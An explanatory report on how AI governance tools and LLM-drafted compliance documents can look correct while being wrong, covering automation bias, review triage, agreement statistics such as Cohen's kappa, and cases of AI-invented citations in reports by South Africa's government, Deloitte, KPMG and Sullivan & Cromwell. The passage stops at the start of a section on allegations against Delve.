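# Why AI governance tools can look correct while being wrong: over-reliance and verification in organisational oversight

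## What are AI governance tools, and how is their output reviewed?

AI governance is the work of keeping AI systems, and the organisations that build or use them, within the law and within defensible limits. Much of this work is paperwork. Before deploying an AI system, a company may write a risk assessment, compare its safeguards with the requirements of a standard, gather evidence for auditors and draft policies for its staff. People used to write nearly all of these documents. AI products now draft many of them, and a person reads the result and approves it.

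The phrase "AI governance tool" has two meanings. In policy circles it means an instrument for governing AI. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a survey for the nonprofit World Privacy Forum, defines these as "socio-technical" tools for mapping, measuring or managing an AI system and its risks, so as to put trustworthy AI into practice. It lists six types: practical guidance, self-assessment questionnaires, procedural frameworks, technical frameworks, code or software, and instruments that give a score or classification. Examples include the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, the self-assessment scoring systems of Canada and Dubai, and the testing software that Singapore's government publishes. Some tools involve no software. When Hendrix (2024), in *How To Assess AI Governance Tools*, asked Kaye for a memorable example, she chose the bidding process that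 Chilean government agencies follow when they buy AI. She also told him that 38% of the 18 tools she and Dixon reviewed included faulty methods.

An AI governance tool can also be a product that uses AI to write or check governance documents. These products usually use a large language model (LLM), an AI model trained on text, to write and judge the documents. Vanta, which sells compliance software, offers an agent that answers questions such as "Is my Risk Management Policy audit ready?" The company announced that the agent would later draft policies and create controls, which are safeguards such as a quarterly review of who has access to what. In *Vanta Agent*, a help page for the product, DeLange warns that the AI can make mistakes and asks users to verify its responses.

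Auditors have adopted AI quickly. In a webinar poll of 743 audit professionals, the research firm Gartner (2026) found that 60% use it to draft audit issues, ratings or reports, 41% to review drafts, and 35% for risk assessment and audit planning. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) surveyed 373 senior internal auditors in North America in late 2025 and found higher use for risk assessment, with 25% using AI for it extensively and another 39% occasionally. People who join a Gartner webinar may be keener on AI than their colleagues, so Gartner's figures may be too high, but AI use would still be common at half those rates.

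AI governance platforms fit both meanings. They keep an inventory of a company's AI systems, track the risks of each and assemble documentation for auditors. Gartner's *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) forecasts $492 million of spending on AI governance in 2026 and more than $1 billion by 2030. Such software also determines who answers which questions. According to ServiceNow's *Assessment templates reference*, a full conformity assessment under the EU AI Act requires a compliance analyst or manager, but the system's owner or a business user can complete a template for systems that may fall under the Act. So the person who wants the system deployed can also give the answers that determine whether a more demanding assessment follows.

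Both kinds of tool produce a governance output, which is a document or verdict that people use to oversee an AI system or an organisation's conduct. The rest of this report covers both but focuses on the AI products, because they produce long documents faster than anyone can check them.

### A risk assessment with 400 claims

In a hypothetical case, a company plans to buy an AI system that screens job applicants. Its compliance team uses an LLM tool to write the risk assessment, which is sixty pages long and contains 400 factual claims. Typical claims are that the vendor tested the system on 12,000 past applications, that the vendor deletes applicants' data after 90 days, and that a recruiter looks at every rejection. Forty of the claims are wrong, but nobody in the company knows how many are wrong or which ones they are.

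The 10% error rate keeps the arithmetic simple and is not an estimate of how real tools perform. The count excludes judgements such as "residual risk: medium" because nobody can look up the right answer to them.

### From source data to sign-off

The process begins with source data, meaning the records, logs, laws or publications that a claim is supposed to rest on. In the invented company, these are the vendor's contract and test report, the company's own hiring logs and the text of the relevant laws. Tools often fetch such material directly. The Journal of Accountancy describes accountants who connect a tool to a client's systems and pull evidence into a live dashboard, replacing the dozens of screenshots or Excel files that clients once submitted. The compliance officer who sets up the connections in the invented company sees a list of systems with a green tick beside each. Complaints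 from rejected applicants sit in a recruiter's inbox that nobody connected, and the list does not show that they are missing. The ticks also do not show whether the connected records are right. CalCPA, the California accountants' society, reminds auditors that they must test whether the data going into such a tool are accurate and complete, and that a green dashboard is not sufficient evidence on its own.

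Tate and Yang report in *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* that a "content creator" with an AI tool can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, sometimes in a field where the creator has no expertise, and that an expert then needs hours to correct it. By their account, the creator once did about 80% of the work and now does less than 20%. These percentages are impressions from an industry panel and conversations with organisations rather than measurements, but the direction of the shift is hard to doubt. The employee who prompts the tool sees finished prose with headings and citations. She can't tell which sentences the model took from a record and which it composed from patterns in its training text, because both read the same.

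Four hundred claims are too many for a busy reviewer to check, so the company relies on triage, which means sorting outputs or claims to decide which ones a person will examine. The same tool does this sorting, and it marks 100 claims "needs review" and 300 "low risk".

*Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), written for audit firms by the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), includes a realistic hypothetical example of this step. An LLM extracts signs of risk from a client's contracts, such as refund terms or contingent payments. Another component uses these signs to score each contract, and the auditor tests only the contracts that score above a threshold. The auditor can see which signs put a contract into the sample, but by default no person reviews how each contract was sorted. The firm relies on having tested the tool beforehand, on the tool referring uncertain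 cases to a person, and on auditors watching for sorting errors. The FRC presents this as one possible design and says it may not be the best.

The reviewer in the invented company therefore opens a queue of 100 claims, each with the tool's citation beside it. The other 300 claims are not in her queue. If she follows a citation, she sees the passage the tool picked. She won't see an amendment that changed 90 days to 180 unless she looks for it, because the tool cited the original contract. People often call her the "human in the loop". The FRC applies that term to anyone who directs, authorises or reviews an AI system's actions or outputs while it runs, which would include a manager who authorises outputs without reading them.

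That manager is the head of compliance, who signs. He sees a two-page summary and a status line, "100 of 100 flagged items resolved". Neither shows how long the reviewer spent on each item, whether she opened any of the sources, or that no human read 300 of the claims.

Finally, the document goes to the people who rely on it, such as the board, a customer or perhaps a regulator. They get sixty orderly pages with a name and a date at the end, but no logs or triage settings. They may also misunderstand the document's purpose. The FRC warns that auditors may treat the output of an AI risk-assessment tool as a conclusion when it was meant to inform their own judgement. A board member, who knows less about the tool than an auditor does, seems at least as likely to make that mistake.

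### Errors caught, errors missed

Scoring any of this requires ground truth, the correct answer for each claim. We have it for the invented case, where 40 of the 400 claims are wrong. A real company would have to investigate every claim to get it, and even a perfect match with the source data might not be enough, because a claim can agree with a mistaken hiring log and still be false.

Suppose that the 100 claims the tool flagged include 20 of the 40 wrong ones, and that the reviewer recognises 15 of those 20 as wrong.

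- Triage recall is the share of all wrong items that triage sends to a reviewer: 20 of 40, or 50%.
- Catch rate is the share of the wrong items a reviewer sees that she recognises as wrong: 15 of 20, or 75%.

Multiplying these rates gives 37.5%, so the review as a whole found 15 of the 40 errors and left 25 in the document. A company that tested only its reviewers would correctly report 75%, but the board would learn very little from that figure about the risk assessment in front of it.

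The 25 surviving errors are of two kinds. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on experiments with simulated flight tasks, gives the standard definitions. People make a commission error when they follow an automated directive without verifying it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it. In document review this means accepting a wrong output, as the reviewer did with five claims in her queue. People make an omission error when they fail to notice a problem because the automated aid failed to detect it. The 20 wrong claims that the tool marked "low risk" are omission errors, though the reviewer can hardly be blamed for claims she never received. Omission errors can also involve problems outside the 400 claims. If the draft never mentions the applicants' complaints, and the reviewer doesn't think of them because the tool didn't flag them, she has missed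 a problem that scoring the 400 claims won't reveal.

Researchers often attribute both kinds of error to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's output without enough checking, even when other information contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of the evidence on AI risks, defines it similarly. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish a weak form from a strong one. For example, a tool might report that the vendor deletes data after 90 days when the amended contract specifies 180. A reviewer who has the contract in a shared folder but never opens it shows the weak form. One who reads the contract but keeps the tool's figure anyway, assuming the tool must be right, shows the strong form.

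They also exclude some mistakes that look like automation bias from the outside. A reviewer who cannot see the contract has no contrary evidence to neglect, so her mistake is not automation bias. A mistake caused by an unreasonable workload may not be automation bias either. A reviewer with one hour for 100 claims has 36 seconds for each, and she will pass most of them unchecked whatever she thinks of the tool. These exclusions matter in practice because training on cognitive bias does not help a reviewer who lacks the necessary documents or time.

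The wider term "over-reliance", which covers all of these reviewers, means accepting a tool's outputs more often than their accuracy warrants. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat it as a behaviour, separate from the feeling of trust, and point out that people may also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload. In the reviewer's queue, 80 claims were right. If she accepted those and the five wrong ones she missed, she accepted 85 claims when the tool's accuracy warranted accepting only 80.

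The totals can mislead, however. A colleague who rejects 20 of the 100 claims at random accepts exactly 80, which matches the tool's accuracy, but on average he catches only four of the 20 errors and rejects 16 correct claims. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. The colleague does both. Good review depends on telling correct claims from incorrect ones and acting on the difference.

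### What a signature may mean

When the head of compliance signs the risk assessment, he may be vouching for any of three things.

He may mean that it is complete, with text under every heading in the template and a status for every flagged item. This check takes minutes and finds none of the 40 errors, because it doesn't test whether the claims are right. The FRC also asks reviewers to confirm that an output is complete, but in its board-minutes example that involves reading the underlying material to see whether anything important is missing, which can take a day.

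He may mean that someone who knows the company read it and found it plausible. Tate and Yang found that organisations send AI drafts to experts for "sanity checks", which sounds like this kind of reading, but also expect the same experts to fix the errors and provide the final endorsement. Such a reader would question a claim that the company has forty offices if it has three, but she would have no reason to question 90 days, which is a normal period for deleting data.

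Or he may mean that somebody checked it against its sources. Only this check would reliably catch the error in the retention period, and only if the person found the amendment as well as the original contract.

The FRC gives an example of each kind of review. In the first, an AI tool summarises a client's board minutes, and the hypothetical firm requires the auditor to read the minutes too. In the second, the tool sorts contracts by risk, and the firm asks only that the auditor consider whether the sorting fits what he or she knows of the client. The FRC explains the reasoning behind each choice at length, but the company's risk assessment has only a signature, so the board has to guess which kind of review was done.

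## How can an output be wrong without looking wrong?

A reader can spot some errors from the document alone, such as when a risk assessment puts the vendor's head office in two different cities. The reader can find others, like the 90-day retention period, only by checking something outside the document.

### Errors that reading does not reveal

An LLM can invent a source. It may cite section 4.3 of a vendor's test report when the report ends at section 3, and the citation looks like any other. Published reports have contained invented citations. An LLM may also invent a category by filing a safeguard under a subdomain that the classification scheme doesn't contain, as Voicu (2026) warns in *Validating LLM-Generated Control Mappings Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, an article for the industry association Cloud Security Alliance. Reviewers easily miss such a label, although a simple program that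 compares every label with the official list would catch it.

A real source can also fail to support the claim it is cited for. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) states that the US Supreme Court endorsed the four-fifths rule, a test for discrimination in hiring, in the Griggs case. But the court decided Griggs in 1971, and federal agencies published the guidelines that contain the rule in 1978. Griggs is a landmark case on hiring requirements that look neutral but exclude one group more than another, so a knowledgeable reader would expect to see it cited, and anyone who looks it up will find that it exists. A reader would find the mistake only by comparing the dates or by searching the judgment for the four-fifths threshold, which isn't there.

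Wrong classifications often come with a plausible explanation. Voicu describes a safeguard that requires policies for the security of an AI model's training pipeline. In a scheme that sorts safeguards by what they do, it belongs under governance, because a policy sets expectations but does not itself stop an attack. An LLM that responds to the words "training pipeline security" may file it under prevention and explain that it reduces the risk of tampering with training data. Few reviewers would object, and the company would then count a written policy as a working defence.

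Omissions are even harder to spot, since every sentence in the document may be true. Suppose that 100 Black men, 100 Black women, 100 white men and 100 white women apply for jobs at the invented company, and that the screening system passes 50, 10, 10 and 50 of them, respectively. The risk assessment correctly reports that Black and white applicants pass at the same rate, 60 out of 200, and that men and women do too. It doesn't mention that Black women pass at 10% and Black men at 50%, because nobody compared combinations of race and gender. Kaye and Dixon describe this problem, which researchers call "fairness gerrymandering".

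Omissions can also start in the source data. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026) compares an expert ranking of 20 security risks with a large collection of recorded incidents, and finds that three of the risks cannot be measured in that collection. If a tool compiled a risk register from those incidents alone, the register would leave out all three risks and still look complete.

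Finally, a document can report a measure that is valid in one setting and misleading in another. The vendor may truthfully say that its system satisfies the four-fifths rule. But satisfying the rule is much weaker evidence that the system treats applicants fairly than a board member may assume, for reasons that involve both the rule's history and its arithmetic.

### How 85% accuracy can hide weak agreement

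Wrong classifications are the easiest of these errors to count, and a natural place to count them is in a control mapping, a table that matches the safeguards in one standard to the categories of another. As Voicu points out, there is usually no authoritative version to compare it with. A company testing an LLM's mapping therefore asks an expert to classify the same controls and reports how often the two agree.

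That percentage can make the tool look better than it is. Suppose the expert puts 170 of 200 controls under prevention and the other 30 under governance, and the tool sorts them as follows.

| | Tool: prevention | Tool: governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert: prevention | 155 | 15 | 170 |
| Expert: governance | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

The two agree on 170 of the 200 controls, or 85%. But a tool that labelled every control "prevention" would also score 85%.

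Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two raters who assigned labels at random in these proportions would agree on 74.5% of the controls (0.85 × 0.85 for prevention plus 0.15 × 0.15 for governance). Kappa is then (0.85 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or 0.41. The tool that always answers "prevention" gets a kappa of zero. If the expert had split the controls 120 to 80, with the same 15 errors in each direction, accuracy would still be 85% but kappa would be 0.69.

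Voicu exaggerates in calling a kappa of 0.4 "near-random". *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026) sets out the conventional scale, on which 0.4 marks the border between "fair" and "moderate" agreement. Random labelling in the same proportions would get four or five of the 30 governance controls right, while the tool got 15. But it still missed the other 15, and a company that read only the 85% figure would not know that.

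### The Cloud Security Alliance demonstration

Voicu's July 2026 article proposes five tests for LLM-written mappings. She takes the approach from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, where researchers have long had to validate tests without knowing the right answers. To try it out, she had an unnamed LLM map 20 of the 243 controls in the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix to a risk taxonomy called FAIR-CAM.

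The matrix groups controls by subject, such as model development or governance, while FAIR-CAM groups them by function. A control's function may be to prevent, detect or respond to losses, to find and correct weaknesses in other controls, or to support decisions, for example by setting expectations. For each control, the LLM had to return a domain, a subdomain and a function.

**Coherence** is agreement with human experts. The LLM and one expert reached a kappa of 0.847, which on 20 controls means they disagreed about one or two. Voicu rates this a pass and says it exceeds what many expert panels achieve on ambiguous material. But she also argues that the fair standard for an LLM is how well humans agree with each other on the same task, and measuring that takes at least two experts. The expert also labelled only the broad domains, so the result doesn't show whether the subdomains and functions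 were right.

**Consistency**, in Voicu's sense, means that the output follows the taxonomy's rules. Each category must exist, and each subdomain must belong to the domain above it. The mapping broke none of 82 such rules, which is good evidence that the LLM invented no categories. But it is not evidence that the LLM chose the right ones, since a policy wrongly filed under prevention would still be in a valid category.

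**Convergent validity** means that a different method gives the same answer. Published tables link the AI Controls Matrix to a third standard, the CIS Controls, and link that standard to FAIR-CAM, so following both links produces a mapping without the LLM. This worked for only 11 of the 20 controls, and the LLM's answer matched on seven of them, for a kappa of 0.463. Voicu counts this as a failure but attributes the four mismatches to ambiguity in the tables' interpretation of a control. She may be right. Either link can be wrong, so a mismatch shows that there is an error but not whether it lies in the tables or in the LLM's answer.

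**Adversarial discrimination** uses pairs of descriptions that share most of their wording but differ in function. One control might require staff to assess adversarial threats to an AI model, while its twin requires them to protect the model against adversarial threats. The LLM distinguished three of eight pairs. Voicu calls this the most important failure, because a company that confuses studying a threat with resisting it will overestimate its defences. She says human reviewers would notice the difference immediately, but reports no human score on the eight pairs. A reviewer of a real mapping would also see one control at a time, with a rationale attached and no twin for comparison.

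**Stability and sensitivity** tests check whether labels change when they should. When Voicu reworded controls without altering their meaning, the LLM kept the same label 79% of the time, which she rates as marginal. When she changed a description enough to alter its proper category, the LLM changed its label every time. That perfect score is hard to reconcile with the near-identical pairs, unless these changes were more obvious. Her published example replaces "establish policies and procedures" with "implement automated configuration scanning", which is a change of much more than a word or two.

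All of these samples are small. By a standard calculation, three out of eight is compatible with a true success rate from about 14% to 69%, and seven out of 11 with one from 35% to 85%. Voicu suggests that 20 to 30 well-chosen controls are enough for a reliable kappa, but the comparison of security experts with incident data shows how imprecise kappa can be with a slightly smaller sample. Its 17 measurable risks gave a kappa of 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. The interval includes zero, so the agreement may be no better than chance.

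The good and bad results are consistent with each other. If a tenth of the 243 controls sit on a boundary between categories, a random sample of 20 will contain about two of them. The LLM could map every boundary control wrongly and still agree with the expert on 18 of the 20. Voicu concludes that the mappings are "trustworthy in aggregate", but the company will act on individual rows. The rows most likely to be wrong are the ones where a mistake changes the company's view of a risk.

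### Why consistent answers are not evidence of correct ones

The article also gives a higher kappa, 0.924, which measures agreement among four raters, the expert and three separate runs of the LLM. Three of the six possible pairs match the expert with a run, and the other three match one run with another. If the pairs with the expert average 0.847, the others must average about 1.0 to bring the overall figure to 0.924. (The pooled statistic, Fleiss' kappa, is close to an average of the pairs but not exactly equal to it.) So the three runs gave practically identical labels. Counting them as three raters raised the score without adding independent evidence that the labels were right.

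Repetition helps little because it reveals only one of the two parts of the average squared error in a set of estimates. Those parts are the squared bias, which depends on how far the average estimate is from the truth, and the variance, which measures how much the estimates scatter around their own average. Suppose the invented company asks its tool five times what share of rejected applications a recruiter looked at, and gets 95%, 96%, 95%, 94% and 95%. The hiring logs show 62%. The bias is 33 percentage points, so its square is 1,089, while the variance is 0.4. The company can learn about the variance by running the tool again, but somebody has to check the logs to find the bias.

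Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, makes a related objection to a paper by Anthropic researchers on whether AI failures are systematic or scattered. Measuring the systematic and scattered parts of the error requires known correct answers, which benchmarks supply and most governance work lacks. Kinne worries that a model's outputs could gradually drift from reality while staying consistent with each other and passing every validation check. She gives no measured case of a language model doing this, and she founded VeracIQ, a patent-pending method for detecting it. But the company with the five answers near 95% has the same problem without any drift.

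How much repetition helps depends on why the tool errs. Suppose the company generates each of the 400 claims in the risk assessment three times, and 10% of the claims are wrong each time. If the errors are independent, all three versions will be wrong for at most one claim in a thousand, or fewer than one expected in the whole document. But if the tool errs because it keeps fetching the original contract and never the amendment, all three versions will get the same 40 claims wrong. Real tools presumably fall in between. Disagreement between versions is more useful to a reviewer than agreement, because if one run gives 90 days and another gives 180, she knows that at least one is wrong and where to look.

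People can produce the same empty agreement without an LLM. One person wrote the manual behind *AppSec Core* (2026), a structured model of secure software engineering, and also made and reviewed its control mappings. A comparison with outside references found agreement well above chance, but the paper discloses that some of the mappings had been corrected using an earlier run of the same check, so part of the agreement was built in. The paper also corrects figures of 100% and 97.46% reported in earlier preprints.

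### Measures that do not fit the question

In their 2023 survey, Kaye and Dixon looked for measures of fairness and explanation that researchers had already criticised. They found at least one of three (the four-fifths rule, SHAP and LIME) in seven of the 18 tools they reviewed in detail, which is the source of the 38% figure. VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds* overstates this finding, because a tool counted even if it only mentioned one of the measures. The figure describes a small group of tools three years ago. It isn't an error rate, because Kaye and Dixon didn't run the tools to see how often their results were wrong.

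The criticism of the measures has held up better. Under the four-fifths rule, an employer divides each group's selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. A result below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, which means the procedure disadvantages the group. If 30% of men and 24% of women pass a screening, the ratio is exactly 0.8, so the employer is just within the limit.

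The ratio ignores how many people applied. If five of ten men and three of ten women pass, it is 0.6, but the groups would be equal if two decisions had gone the other way. With 10,000 of each and pass rates of 30% and 25%, the ratio is 0.83, which satisfies the rule even though 500 fewer women passed, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. Under the 1978 guidelines, smaller differences can still amount to adverse impact, and larger ones may not. In 2023 the chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency that enforces the law on job discrimination, called the rule "a check" and said it was worrying when vendors suggested that meeting the 80% threshold was enough. Some researchers now guard against misleading results from small numbers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), for example, finds adverse impact only if the ratio is below 0.8 and the difference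 is also statistically significant.

The ratio also doesn't show whether the right people passed. New York City's law on AI in hiring requires this kind of ratio, and *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) explains that it is attractive because an auditor can calculate it without knowing which applicants were qualified. Because the ratio ignores qualifications, a system that picked applicants at random would get a nearly perfect score. The paper calls the ratio "limited and misleading" when it is the only test of fairness.

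These caveats tend to disappear when programmers turn the rule into code. Andrews's *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* names three software packages that use or refer to the rule outside US employment: Aequitas from the University of Chicago, IBM's AI Fairness 360 and BlackBoxAuditing. The Monetary Authority of Singapore mentions Aequitas in its method for assessing fairness in finance, though Kaye told Andrews that she didn't know how much this affected the results. The threshold may soon lose its legal basis while remaining in use. The EEOC plans to rescind the interpretive parts of the 1978 guidelines, and the National Law Review gives November 2026 as the projected date for final action. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the plan has gone to the White House for review. No final rule had appeared by early December.

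SHAP and LIME are methods for explaining why an AI system produced a particular output. SHAP adapts Lloyd Shapley's 1951 formula for working out how much each player contributes to a cooperative game, treating the system's inputs as the players. In Kaye and Dixon's example, a model estimates California house prices, and SHAP gives median income a value of +0.92 and the age of the houses −0.22. LIME takes random samples close to the case in question and fits a simpler model to the system's outputs for those samples.

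The numbers in an explanation depend on choices and approximations that the reader can't see, but two decimal places make them look like findings about the system. Suppose the hiring system relies on applicants' postcodes and commuting distances, which carry almost the same information. An analyst who treats them as separate inputs may find two small effects, while one who combines them may find a large effect. LIME can also give a different explanation when it is run again on the same applicant, because it uses random samples. SHAP and LIME usually explain one decision at a time, so a chart for one rejected applicant can't support a claim such as "age plays no part in the system's decisions", even though it would look very convincing beside that claim. Kaye and Dixon cite a survey in which many data scientists who used SHAP tools could not accurately describe what the values meant, and a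 compliance officer is unlikely to do better.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also listed tools with these measures in its public catalogue. Kaye and Dixon counted at least 12 in their report, although Andrews writes that they found 15. Karine Perset, who leads the OECD's work on AI governance, told Andrews that the organisation agreed with the concerns but could not vet every tool and did not endorse any. By July 2025 the catalogue held 938 tools. In *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools*, Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues (2026) sorted them by purpose, without testing whether they work, and found many for transparency, fairness and robustness but far fewer for explainability.

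The people who make the tools seldom report testing them either. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 226 tools and found that only 36.3% came with any evidence that their creators had checked whether they were usable or effective, even though a hypothetical case study counted as evidence. Even a serious check before release might not be enough. *Uncovering Areas for AI Governance Tools Refinement through Real-World Use Case Analysis* (Kaye, 2025) compared how Canada, Chile and Singapore apply their tools and concluded that some shortcomings may come to light only once people use a tool.

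## Which faulty documents have passed review, and how were they found out?

Since 2025, governments, consultancies and a leading law firm have released documents with false citations despite rules or reviews meant to prevent them. Two of the documents discussed below, South Africa's draft AI policy and Deloitte's review of an Australian welfare system, were written for governance purposes. A KPMG marketing report and a bankruptcy motion were not, but their errors are recorded in unusual detail.

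### South Africa's draft AI policy

The draft was South Africa's first national AI policy and a step towards formal regulation. Cabinet approved it on 25 March and 1 April 2026 (Nozulela, 2026), and the government published it on 10 April for two months of public comment.

At least six of the document's 67 academic citations were invented, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) puts the share at 10% or more, though six would be about 9%. ITWeb reports that the news outlet News24 discovered the invented citations and published its story on 25 April. The communications department then checked the reference list and confirmed the problem.

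The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April, and a formal notice followed in June. Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026) quotes him as saying that the most plausible cause was AI-generated citations that nobody had properly verified. He also promised to hold those responsible to account. Cabinet had approved the draft twice, evidently without looking up the references. Ministers would not be expected to do that themselves, and they presumably assumed that the department had done it.

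### Deloitte's reports for governments

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte in December 2024 to examine its Targeted Compliance Framework, the rules and software for penalising benefit recipients who miss obligations such as job-search appointments. The department wanted independent advice on whether the system was working as intended, so Deloitte had to compare the software with legislation and policy. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The final report was 237 pages long.

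Deloitte reviewed the AI output that went into its report. In a letter to Australia's finance department, Deloitte (2025) said everyone on the team had been trained in the responsible use of AI, including the importance of checking all outputs against source materials. The reviewers corrected some errors and missed others. Deloitte didn't say how many of each, so nobody outside the firm can work out what share of the errors the review caught.

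The welfare department had agreed to let Deloitte analyse the system's code with a tool based on ChatGPT. Near the end of the project, the team also used AI for two "publishing related tasks": shortening a summary of a Federal Court case, and completing the citations and formatting them to a style guide. For the citations, staff gave the tool their full source list and the draft citations. Deloitte traced the false citations to its use of generative AI, and the department understood these two tasks to be the likely cause, although they look like the safest uses of AI in the project.

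The department later released its correspondence, in which Rishniw (2025), a deputy secretary, forwarded a journalist's list of suspect sources to Deloitte. The list included two books attributed to the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford that she had never written, one of them cited on five pages, and a journal article that did not appear to exist. A fourth reference named a real author, Terry Carney, and the right issue of a real journal, but gave the wrong title. Deloitte had cited it to support a point about modular design. According to the journalist, Carney's article argues against excessive conditions in social security. Deloitte's report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

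Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed the problem when he read a passage mentioning one of the Crawford books. According to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, Rudge had never heard of the book, and its title was outside Crawford's field. He alerted the media, and the Australian Financial Review published the story on 22 August 2025.

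Deloitte repaid the final instalment of A$97,587, just over a fifth of the contract's value. It also told the finance department that the welfare department knew the "nature and cause" of the errors. Rishniw disputed this, writing that Deloitte had apologised for poorly transcribed citations but had never told her department that AI was the cause. By her account, Deloitte also acknowledged that it had not followed its policy on telling clients about its use of AI.

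More than a dozen of the earlier errors were gone from the corrected report that went online on 3 October, according to Region. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) describes the changes on its web page as a small number of corrections to references and footnotes. But Deloitte's own list of changes also includes a revised summary of the court case, because the first summary contained errors. The list mentions a new disclosure of the approved code-analysis tool, but no disclosure of the AI that worked on the citations.

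Rudge told the Associated Press, in a story carried by Newsday, that misquoting a judge was more serious than inventing academic works, because the report was in effect an audit of the department's legal compliance. That seems right, because a department that relies on a false quotation from a judgment can misunderstand the law it has to follow, whereas a false book title misleads readers about what the consultants read.

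Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings. This may well be true of findings that came from the analysis of the code. But if a finding does not change when its cited source turns out not to exist, it was never based on that source. Rudge described the citations of his colleagues' work as "tokens of legitimacy".

A similar case in Canada followed within weeks, as Fortune (2025) reported. The province of Newfoundland and Labrador had paid Deloitte almost C$1.6 million for a plan to address health worker shortages. The Independent, a local news outlet, found that the plan cited research papers that don't exist, some attributed to real researchers. Deloitte Canada said it had used AI selectively to support a small number of citations. It promised to correct them and stood by its recommendations.

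### KPMG's report on agentic AI

In October 2025, KPMG released *Total Experience*, a report based on its annual study of customer service. The report included case studies of companies and public bodies that supposedly use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. KPMG says it expects all staff to validate content and verify sources when they use AI, but it has not said whether anyone did so for this report.

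GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and false citations, examined all 45 citations. Its *Chasing the Hallucinations* rated only five as accurate. Another 28 pointed to a real source but gave the wrong title, author or other details, and 12 were too vague or flawed to trace. About half of the cited claims appeared to be false or misattributed.

GPTZero also published its verdict on whether each of the 33 traceable sources supported KPMG's claim, so readers can compare the two kinds of error.

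| | Supports the claim | Partly supports it | Does not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 accurate citations | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 28 flawed citations | 11 | 5 | 12 |

The accurate citations supported their claims no more often than the flawed ones, though the numbers are small. One of the five was a real article about the bank UBS and a Microsoft AI platform that didn't describe any AI agents. A reviewer who checked only that the article existed would have approved the claim. Another source, about the Dutch telecoms company KPN, mentioned human agents rather than AI agents.

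GPTZero found the report through an automated search and then had an expert examine the sources. The Financial Times asked the organisations described in the report about its claims, and International Accounting Bulletin lists their replies. UBS called the claims about it "factually incorrect", Swiss Federal Railways said "not accurate" and Transport for London said "misleading". NHS Greater Manchester said the description did not really align with the press release it seemed to be based on. These replies are better evidence than GPTZero's counts, because GPTZero profits from finding false citations and treats a paraphrased title as a fault even when the source is easy to identify.

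KPMG removed the report and opened an investigation. Trade publications and a Czech newspaper had already covered the report. GPTZero suspects that nobody at KPMG checked the citations before publication, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that the extent of AI involvement is unconfirmed.

Other large consultancies have faced similar accusations. A month before KPMG withdrew its report, EY withdrew one on cyber risks in loyalty schemes after researchers alleged that it contained invented data and references. GPTZero then found false sources in four reports by PwC Middle East, according to The Decoder. In one, PwC claimed without evidence that governments in Denmark, Saudi Arabia, the US and Australia relied on a product it was promoting. PwC said it was updating a limited number of citations. GPTZero has since published an investigation of Accenture.

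### Sullivan & Cromwell's court filing

Sullivan & Cromwell is one of the most prestigious law firms in the US. It represented the liquidators of the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate whose founder US prosecutors had accused of running a global scam. On 9 April 2026 the firm filed an emergency motion asking a New York bankruptcy court for temporary orders to protect assets while the case was pending.

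The firm had more safeguards than most. In a letter to the judge, Sullivan & Cromwell (2026) described two training modules that lawyers must complete before they can use AI tools. The training includes the instruction to "trust nothing and verify everything", and the office manual requires lawyers to check every citation independently. The firm also has a procedure for reviewing legal citations, whether or not AI was involved. The lawyers who prepared the motion did not follow the AI policy, and the citation review then missed the errors.

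The firm's corrections listed about three dozen errors over three pages, according to The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026). Several involved passages that do not appear in the real cases cited. The motion cited one case, *Soundview Elite*, by the right name but with the wrong volume, page and year. The firm also had to replace a quotation from another case, about a defendant who "obscured the disposition of estate assets", with different words from the same judgment. Most lawyers would probably have found both citations plausible until they opened the judgments.

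Boies Schiller Flexner, the opposing firm, found errors and pointed them out in a public filing. Andrew Dietderich, the Sullivan & Cromwell partner who signed the letter, learned of them a week after his firm filed the motion. He apologised to the judge and to the opposing lawyers, and the firm filed a corrected version.

Sullivan & Cromwell also reread its other filings in the case. It found smaller mistakes in five of them, such as wrong page numbers, and did not attribute these to AI. So the firm's review had been letting ordinary human errors through as well. Most of those would do little harm compared with an invented quotation, since a reader with the wrong page number can usually still find the passage.

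### The allegations against Delve

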